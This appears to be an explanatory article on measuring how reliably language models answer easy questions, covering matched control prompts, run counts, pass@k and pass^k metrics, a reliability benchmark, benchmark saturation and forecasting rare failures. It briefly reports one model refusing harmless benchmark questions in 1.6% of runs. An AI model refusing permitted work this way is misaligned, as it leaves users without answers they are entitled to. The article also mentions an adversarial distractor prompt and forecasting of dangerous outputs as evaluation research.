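Adding text to a prompt changes its length and rhythm as well as its content. If a model starts answering the car wash question correctly once the tester adds "My car is parked at home", the new fact may have helped, or any extra sentence might have had the same effect.

CORE-100 separates these explanations with two more versions of each scenario. One states the deciding fact without giving the answer, for example "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The other replaces that fact with an irrelevant clause of matching length and grammar, here the one about the couch's light gray cover. The difference between the two scores is the effect of stating the fact.

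Llama 4 Scout chose the right action in 80.4% of runs with no added clause, 80.6% with an irrelevant clause and 96.7% with the deciding fact. The gain of about 16 percentage points therefore came from the information rather than the extra text. The gain was 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and at most 7 for the stronger models, which had less room to improve. Across all ten models, the irrelevant clause alone changed the score by between −2.3 and +0.1 points.

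Those small changes also bear on the claim that irrelevant details distract language models, since a single dull detail hardly affected the answers to these everyday choices. A sentence that an attacker has selected for its effect, like CatAttack's remark about cats, is a different case. Comparing it with a matched neutral sentence would show whether its content caused the errors.

*RiddleBench* (2025) shows the risk of omitting such a control. It added one misleading or distracting sentence to several kinds of puzzle and tested the reasoning model QwQ 32B. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points on seating puzzles but rose by 2.7 points on puzzles about family relations. *RiddleBench* suggests that the added sentence may have disrupted a bad habit and forced the model to reason better. The rise could also be noise or an effect of the longer prompt, and there is no way to tell without a matched sentence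 for comparison.

### Building a set from one prompt

A tester can use a few prompts to apply all these designs to one failure. Every prompt in the example below ends with "Should I walk or drive?"

| Version | Prompt | Right answer | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 metres away. | Drive | The model can make the error |
| New number | I want to wash my car. The car wash is 80 metres away. | Drive | Whether the error depends on one exact prompt |
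| Constraint removed | I want to buy a gift card. The car wash is 50 metres away. | Walk | Whether the answer depends on the errand |
| Fact stated | The original, plus "My car is parked at home." | Drive | Whether the model fails only when it has to supply the fact |
| Neutral clause | The original, plus "My car is painted dark blue." | Drive | Whether extra text alone changes the answer |

If a model answers "walk" to all five versions, its answer doesn't depend on the errand. A model that answers "drive" to all five would have passed the original question, but it hasn't shown any sensitivity to the errand either. A pattern of "drive" only in the third and fourth rows is harder to explain, and the tester should first check that the result wasn't a fluke and that people give the expected answers to the new versions.

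Even a clean result applies only to this errand. Nezhurina and colleagues call the lack of variety in their problems a key limitation, and one template about Alice cannot support a claim about reasoning in general. To claim that a model misses presence constraints, a tester needs many scenarios with different objects and places, each with its own matched control.

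## Measuring how often a model fails

Control questions show what kind of error a model makes, but measuring how often it makes that error takes repeated runs. A few runs are compatible with a wide range of failure rates.

### What a few runs can show

In Wunderlich's car wash test, five models answered an easy question correctly in all ten runs. A model with a true failure rate of q has a (1 − q)^10 chance of doing this. For a failure rate of 5%, that chance is about 60%, so a tester who stops at ten runs will miss the failure more often than not.

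The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate at which N clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − q)^N = 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

| Runs, all correct | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 5% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 39% | 74% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
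| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 0.997% | less than 0.001% |

Above about 30 runs, 3/N is a good approximation to the limit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same limit for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, and calculates that getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases with no false alarms. The same limit applies to the success rate when every run fails, so a model that is wrong ten times out of ten could still be right in up to 26% of runs.

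The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. Ten answers within one conversation are not independent, because the model can see its earlier replies. Stopping at the first failure is a less obvious mistake. If the true failure rate is 5% and a tester runs the prompt until the model fails, then reports one failure divided by the number of runs, the reported rate will average about 16%.

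Many researchers calculate a 95% interval for a model's success rate as p ± 1.96 standard errors, where p is the observed success rate over N runs and the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows why this is a poor choice for small samples. If every run succeeds, the standard error is zero, which would mean that the tester knows the rate exactly. With one failure in ten runs, the method gives a failure rate between −9% and 29%. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends along with Bayesian intervals, gives 2% to 40%. In the paper's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

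Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. If two equally good models are run ten times each and fail three times in total, all three failures will fall on the same model 21% of the time, giving scores of ten out of ten and seven out of ten.

### More runs or more prompts

A tester who wants to know about a type of question, and not just one prompt, has a second source of uncertainty, because some prompts are harder for the model than others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. For M prompts with N runs each, the variance of the average score is

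(τ² + w/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between prompts and w is the average of p(1 − p) within them. More runs shrink only the second term.

If one in ten prompts of a given type fails half the time and the rest never fail, the overall failure rate is 5%. Running 100 such prompts once each gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Running each prompt ten times reduces it to 1.6 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 1.5. Using the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.7. Repeats are therefore useful for a claim about a particular prompt, but adding new prompts is the better way to support a claim about a whole type. These figures assume that the prompts are a random draw from that type, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs cannot make up for an unrepresentative selection.

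### At least one success, or all of them

Pass@1 is the average share of correct runs. It doesn't show how errors are spread across prompts, which matters to users. A model that gets every prompt right 95% of the time has the same pass@1 as one that always gets 95% of the prompts right and always fails the rest.

Two further measures distinguish these models. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. Pass@k comes from programming, where a developer can generate several programs and use automatic tests to pick one that works. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024) by Yao and colleagues, which tested AI agents on customer service, where an agent gets only one attempt with each customer. For k = 4, the first model has a pass@4 of almost 100% and a pass^4 of 81%. The second model scores 95% on both, because repeating a prompt never changes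 its outcome.

To estimate them, a tester collects n runs of a prompt, counts the c correct ones, and works out what would happen if k of the n runs were drawn at random without replacement:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Six runs contain 15 different sets of four. If five of the six runs are correct, five of those sets contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 5/15.

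| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If runs are independent, the true pass^k is the success rate raised to the power k, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real runs often depart from this because their outcomes are linked. The counting formula is right on average, while raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For five successes in six runs and k = 4, the counting formula gives 33%, while (5/6)^4 is 48%.

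The pass^k estimate is right on average but can be far off for a single prompt. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, which yields a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. The paper presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8^8, or 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with ten it would have been 100%. Because one more success can change the estimate this much, it is only useful when averaged over many prompts.

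*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's ability and pass^k as a pessimistic one. It observes that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

### Scoring a family of prompts

A model can answer one wording perfectly and fail another, so Kelly and colleagues extended both measures to prompt families. Each of their families has four prompts, with six runs per prompt. They define

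family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^4 = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

where a₁ to a₄ are the pass@4 values of the four prompts and b₁ to b₄ are their pass^4 values. The first is the chance that at least one of 16 runs is correct, and the second is the chance that all 16 are.

If a model gets three prompts in a family right six times out of six and the fourth right five times out of six, it has answered correctly in 23 of 24 runs, so its pass@1 is 96%. Its family pass@4 is 1, but its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 1/3. One wrong answer has lowered family pass^4 from 1 to 1/3, and a single wrong answer on a second prompt would lower it to 1/9.

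### Building Humanity's First Exam

These are the main measures in Humanity's First Exam, which Google released on 24 November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google also opened a public contest, running until 15 December, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

Kelly and colleagues first expanded their collection of viral errors into 500 trial prompts and grouped them into 23 basic skills, such as sorting, counting objects and following an arrow. In May and June 2026, they wrote new questions for each skill, called seeds. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. This left 321 seeds.

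They then wrote four variants of each seed by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each variant was meant to test the same skill at the same difficulty, though its answer could differ. It also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven. Six seeds did not yield enough such variants, which left 315 families of five prompts.

Four people tried each seed without tools. Of their 1,260 answers, 80.3% were correct, and the median time was 1.5 minutes per seed. The researchers dropped the 64 families whose seed fewer than three people had solved, and the audit removed another 115. They then cut one variant from each remaining family, choosing one the audit had flagged or, if there was none, a redundant one that models found easy. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families and covers 20 of the original skills. Pictures appear in 79 of the families.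 The researchers published 28 families and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

The human score on the 136 surviving seeds was 90.8%. This is somewhat inflated because the same answers decided which seeds stayed, which also meant the score could not fall below 75%. The reviewer attributed all 50 remaining mistakes to the people rather than the questions. Even on the 86 seeds that all four people solved, the median time was a minute, so some of these prompts are short tasks that a person can't answer at a glance.

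### The scores

The table shows nine of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort that the researchers tested.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
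| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% ± 7.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% ± 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% ± 6.0 |

Small differences in pass@1 become large ones when every run has to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Part of the family pass^4 gap comes from refusals, which count as failures. Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of runs, and without those refusals its family score would have been 67.4%. The researchers argue that a model should not refuse such harmless questions.

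Progress has been quick. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scored 54.2% on family pass^4, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92.4% only a few months later.

Family pass@4 was between 98.5% and 100% for all 18 models. Kelly and colleagues conclude from this that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability and mainly need to become more consistent. But the scores are weak evidence for the claim about ability, because a model that solved one prompt in a family in three of six attempts, and never solved the other three prompts, would still have a family pass@4 of 100%.

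### Steady and occasional failures

The prompt-level results are more informative about ability. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from prompts that it got wrong in only some runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 runs. The scores imply that almost all of them came from about 11 of the 544 prompts, which it failed every time or nearly every time. Its pass@4 was only 0.1 points higher than its pass@1, so retrying hardly helped. GPT-6.2 Sol solved slightly more prompts at least once than Astra did, but was less likely to solve the same prompt every time.

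When GPT-6.2 Astra fails a prompt, a few runs will usually show the failure, and the difficulty is finding the prompt. An occasional failure, however, can easily go unnoticed in six runs.

Failures also seem to depend more on the individual prompt than on the skill it tests. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run had failures on only one of their four prompts. If failures on the four prompts were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 would be 0.938^4, or 77.4%, compared with its actual score of 80.5%. Success on one prompt in a family is therefore little assurance that a model will pass the next.

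However, different models tend to fail the same prompt. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. The variant may be unusually hard for current models, or it may be faulty. The family passed the researchers' manual check, but nobody tested the variant on people.

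### Pictures and reasoning effort

Claude Fable 5.2 attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual errors, mostly misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause for 84% of the failures and put the share of visual errors at 72%. That share depends on the mix of prompts as well as on how well the models interpret images, because 58% of the prompts contain a picture. But the models were also about twice as likely to be wrong on a prompt with a picture as on one without.

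Of 303 counting failures, 173 were off by one or had a single wrong element. GPT-6.2 Astra was not especially weak on pictures, scoring 90.2% on the vision families. Its lowest score was 88.9% on reasoning and language, where it failed two of only 18 families.

More reasoning helped mainly on tasks involving symbols and text. The table gives pass^4 for each family at low effort and at the highest effort tested. The "Math & Algorithmic" group includes sorting lists, editing strings and following rules such as a word limit.

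| Model | All families | Math & Algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% → 92.4% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% → 80.5% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3% → 67.6% | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% → 63.0% | 72.8% → 75.2% | 51.9% → 51.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 86.8% → 85.8% | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% |

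Raising the effort improved the 18 models' scores by an average of 28.5 points on following constraints and 26.0 on rearranging sequences, but only 1.9 on counting objects in pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, gained almost 20 points on vision. The last two models in the table barely changed overall, so a tester cannot assume that raising the effort will make a given model more reliable.

The extra reasoning seems to have made GPT-6.2 Astra more consistent. The share of prompts it solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) was 97.9% at both settings, while the share it solved on all four (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. It needed little reasoning to do this, averaging 204 tokens per answer, compared with 14 at low effort. A little reasoning also helped Gemini 3.6 Flash considerably, raising its score from 8.0% with none to 36.6% at low effort, and high effort raised it to 44.7%.

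### What people find hard

People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions. On the candidate seeds, people answered 76% of Math & Algorithmic questions and 84% of vision questions correctly. On the final seeds, the models scored 98% on Math & Algorithmic questions and 83% on vision. Across the 19 skills with at least five candidate seeds, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Because people and models answered different sets of seeds, only the order of their scores can be compared, not the percentages.

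The way the researchers chose the seeds may have exaggerated the reversal, because every seed had to make some model fail. If models are good at text puzzles, a writer has to make a puzzle fairly intricate before a model fails, which also makes it harder for people. A simple picture may be enough to cause a visual error. Kelly and colleagues report that the five models on the original panel showed the same order across all 315 candidate seeds. This rules out the difference between the two sets as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the selection method, since all 315 seeds had to meet the same requirement.

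Within the final test, human agreement did not predict which questions models would answer correctly. The 18 models averaged 89% on the seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on those that only three had solved. A tester therefore cannot find the questions a model is likely to fail by looking for ones that some people get wrong.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Because the prompts were chosen from ones that models had failed, the scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The filter was not extremely strict. A prompt that each of the five models got wrong in 5% of runs would have had a 64% chance of producing at least one error in 20 runs. But the filter removed most of the questions that every model reliably answers, which are presumably common in ordinary conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% is therefore probably higher than its error rate on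 easy questions in general, but the data don't show by how much.

The researchers reply that most of the models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, and that these models did about equally well on seeds and variants. This is a good answer to the worry that the questions were tailored to the models in the ranking, but it doesn't make the questions typical. The selection may also be biased between companies, because the panel of seven contained three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the selection favoured OpenAI, whose models took first and second place.

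In the human check, people tried only the seeds, which are a quarter of the final prompts, and each person tried a seed once. They averaged 90.8%, and 12 of the 18 models did better on a single try. Nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on every attempt would do so about 21% of the time. That is only a rough guide, since a person who has understood a question once will usually get it right again, but would still make some mistakes through boredom or carelessness.

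Kelly and colleagues reply that models failed seeds and variants at similar rates, so the variants are unlikely to be much harder than the seeds. They also repeated the analysis on only the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ran from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 on the full test. This is convincing evidence that difficult seeds did not create the gap. A few variants could still be faulty, which would matter for a model that fails only about 11 prompts.

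Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct or defensible. If these were spread evenly across the models, each would have about nine, which is a small share of Flash-Lite's errors but an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it would have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted. One example in the grading instructions is a rule that the reply must contain exactly ten words, which a simple program could check more reliably than a language model.

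The researchers acknowledge that some grading errors may remain and that a Google grader could favour Google's models. They reply that the test's reference answers are short and objective and passed several rounds of review. They have a stronger reply to the concern that Gemini generated most of the pictures. People did best on the vision seeds, so the pictures were legible, and a model from another company scored highest on prompts with pictures.

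### When sixteen successes in a row matter

Family pass^4 is a severe standard because all 16 runs must succeed. If each run has an independent 99% chance of success, all 16 will succeed only 85% of the time. At 98% this falls to 72%, and at 95% to 44%. To have a 90% chance of 16 successes, a model can fail no more than about one run in 150. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 of 97.8% would give a family score of 70% if its errors were spread evenly over all prompts and runs. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few families.

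Pass@1 is a better measure than this standard for someone who asks a chatbot one question and can judge the answer. It is also better for a company that can tolerate a few errors among many separate questions, because the expected number of errors depends only on pass@1. A programmer with good automatic tests may care more about pass@k, since the tests will catch the failed attempts.

When one error spoils the whole job and nobody is checking, a model has to succeed many times in a row. Rojas observes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try can fail most tasks with many steps. If the model errs as often on each step as it does on these questions, and no mistake is corrected, failure becomes more likely than success after 17 steps at 96% accuracy and after 35 at 98%. Agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, so they may fail less often than this on real tasks.

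The number 16 comes from the choice of four prompts with four draws each, and has no special meaning for these users. A user with a 30-step process needs a figure for 30, and can estimate it from the failure rate per run if the tester has published one. Establishing such a figure for a single prompt takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that a model has at least a 90% chance of answering one prompt correctly 16 times in a row, a tester would need 455 runs without a failure.

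## Why ordinary test suites miss these failures

Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a language model, but those scores seldom reveal trivial failures. Developers replace easy tests with harder ones once models do well on them, so many easy prompts go untested. The usual ways of sampling, running and scoring tests also hide many of the remaining failures.

### Retiring easy tests

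Researchers tend to introduce a benchmark when the best models fail most of its questions. Scores then climb until they stall at around 90% to 95%. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 6.2% in 2021 to 94.8% by early 2025. Once scores stall, developers tend to call a benchmark saturated and stop reporting it because they assume the remaining errors come from bad questions and wrong answer keys.

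In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Joshua Vendrow, Edward Vendrow and two colleagues at MIT tested this assumption on fifteen old benchmarks. They gave several leading models between 109 and 600 questions from each benchmark and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted questions that were self-contradictory, ambiguous or missing information. One question in SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, states that someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags they have, but the answer listed in the key was 2.

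The researchers call the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks, meaning a score of 100% should be possible. They may have missed faulty questions on which every model agreed with the answer key, but they checked every remaining model error themselves. The table shows the average number of errors per model on six of the sets.

| Benchmark | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share due to faults in the benchmark |
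|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (elementary word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| DROP (reading) | 28.4 | 6.6 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |

Across the 14 text benchmarks, the average model made about 216 errors before the cleaning and 81 afterwards. Developers were right about most of the errors, but more than a third were real. Some of the real errors were on high-school mathematics, which is not trivial, but others were on questions that anyone can answer. In one, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and most of the models identified "it" as the pen instead of the coffee.

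These scores date from January 2025. OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort made no errors on ten of the fifteen sets, although according to the paper's introduction no model passed most of them. The cleaned sets are public, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists a larger platinum version of GSM8K with about 1,210 questions. Nobody seems to have published results on these sets for the models of late 2026, so the nearest substitute is Humanity's First Exam.

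More recent audits also find a mixture of model errors and benchmark errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) examined 58 medical calculations where GPT-5.2's answers were still marked wrong when it had extended reasoning and tools. It attributed 19 of the errors to the benchmark and 29 to the model, and left the cause of the other ten undetermined.

Developers sometimes have good reason to drop a benchmark. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes OpenAI's decision to stop using a coding benchmark on which the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so faulty tests probably explain much of the 19% that the best model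 still failed.

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They define a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models, and measure this with

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7).

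The figure of 29 depends heavily on how SE is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers use the square root of the number of questions, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

The top five models scored between 95.6% and 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam when given a single try, which gives an S of 0.84 under the standard formula. A developer who kept only tests that separate the best models would have dropped the exam on the day it came out. Yet the same five models differed by 12 percentage points in how often they got a whole prompt family right every time.

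### Choosing hard questions

The tests that replace saturated ones are hard by design. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from subject experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*. They first tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions, also screens its questions to make sure they challenge current models.

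*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) formalizes this practice by recommending that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at launch. It calls a benchmark "already dead" if the top model starts at 80%. It also cites a suggestion by Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. A set of easy questions on which models score 96% would fail this standard, even if the other 4% of answers were absurd.

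Filtering out the questions that models can answer also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong answer key, and models solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 98 sound questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question will not match its key. Faulty questions would then make up about 17% of the accepted set, compared with 2% of the submissions.

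Reviewers can remove some of these faults, but many may remain. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had failed, which may be one reason their audit had to remove so many families.

### Too few prompts of each type

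A random sample of ordinary user prompts would include easy questions but could still miss a rare type. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is about an errand with a hidden constraint, and a model always gets these wrong. A suite of 500 random prompts has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of containing none of them.

| How common the type is | Chance that 500 prompts include none | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Number in a million user prompts |
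|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 100 |

If the suite does include one errand question, failing it lowers the model's score by 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. If the model fails these questions only half the time, the chance that one run of the suite records no such failure rises to 78%. At that failure rate, a service that handles a million prompts a day would still give 500 wrong answers of this type daily.

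Real suites may do worse than these figures because the people who write them rarely draw prompts at random from what users ask. They usually write questions subject by subject, and a type of question that nobody thought of will be missing no matter how large the suite is. But a tester who already suspects a particular weakness can write 50 prompts of that type instead of drawing a huge random sample.

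### Averages that hide a weakness

Even when a suite contains the right type of prompt, an average score can hide the failure. The MIT team found an example in DROP, a reading test in which many questions involve dates and numbers. One question named two events from a passage and asked which happened second. Nine models chose the earlier event, and several had just explained that it happened first.

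To test whether this was a fluke, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 new passages and chose two events from each. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the events in the question, for 100 questions in total. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85% wrong, while guessing would have got 50% wrong. Many other models got at least a quarter wrong. The median error rate across all of DROP was under 3%. Each question is worth about half a percentage point on the cleaned DROP sample, so a model could fail this type every time and still have an excellent score.

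An even narrower pattern appeared in the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. When a word problem required exactly 737 buses, the model divided correctly and then rounded up to 738, because one "can't have a fraction of a bus". On similar problems, it made this mistake about 20% of the time when the right answer was prime, and less often when the answer had more divisors. No ordinary breakdown of scores would separate word problems with prime answers from the rest. Vendrow and colleagues found the pattern by reading the model's reasoning on two wrong answers and then generating more problems like them.

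Model reports publish a single number for each benchmark, which makes such patterns harder to find. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes this about the reports on Claude 3 and GPT-4o. Akhtar and colleagues recommend a separate score for each skill. This helps if the categories are narrow enough, but a score for "reading comprehension" would still have hidden the error about the second event.

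Some newer evaluations report more than an average score. The *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 on Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, reports consistency and robustness separately from accuracy. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 for robustness but 0.61 for consistency.

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure called the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Testers report it with the examples that stopped the model from going further. One failure sets the score, so thousands of correct answers cannot hide it. The measure works only for tasks with a natural size and verifiable answers, such as counting, so it would not apply to the car wash question.

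### Test settings and leaked questions

Testers also tend to run models under better conditions than many users get. In its data on model capabilities, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.4 at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. For the platinum benchmarks, the MIT team told models without built-in reasoning to think step by step, and tried different prompts until formatting errors no longer affected the results.

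Testing at a high reasoning setting is sensible for measuring what a model can do, but a suite that used only that setting would have missed GPT-5.5's car wash error, which appeared with thinking off. Running the easy questions again at the default settings would expose such differences, and it would cost relatively little because the answers are short and involve little reasoning.

A suite may also contain a famous prompt whose answer the model has memorized without acquiring the skill it tests, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done with the Alice riddle. A prompt that once exposed a failure can therefore give false reassurance if it stays in the suite.

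Leaked questions seem to matter less for the scores of whole benchmarks, at least among the strongest models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a new set of problems that the data company Scale AI wrote to match GSM8K in difficulty. Models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But many of the leading models showed little or no drop, so memorized questions cannot explain most of their success. Those models are now old, and Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, has been out of service since January 2025.

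Keeping questions secret prevents direct copying, but it may not keep a test useful for long. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This evidence is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can sometimes estimate how bad the rarest failures will be before seeing any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for doing this with dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. The method could in principle work for any failure that a program can detect.

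The method starts by measuring p, the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. A tester can run the prompt many times and count, or calculate the probability of a specific output from the model's token probabilities. Most prompts have a p close to zero, and a few have a higher one. As the number of prompts grows, the highest values of p tend to rise in a predictable way. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score,

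ψ = −log(−log p),

and find that, among the most failure-prone prompts, the score increases roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose a developer measures 1,000 prompts and finds that the worst 1 in 100 fail at least 0.1% of the time, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 1% of the time. Between these two points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If ψ follows a straight line, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

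| Rarity of the prompt | −log p | Failure rate of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.4 | 26% |

An ordinary suite that ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would most likely record no failures. But a service handling a million similar prompts is forecast to receive at least one that the model fails about a quarter of the time.

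To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models of the time and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average miss, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores missed by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

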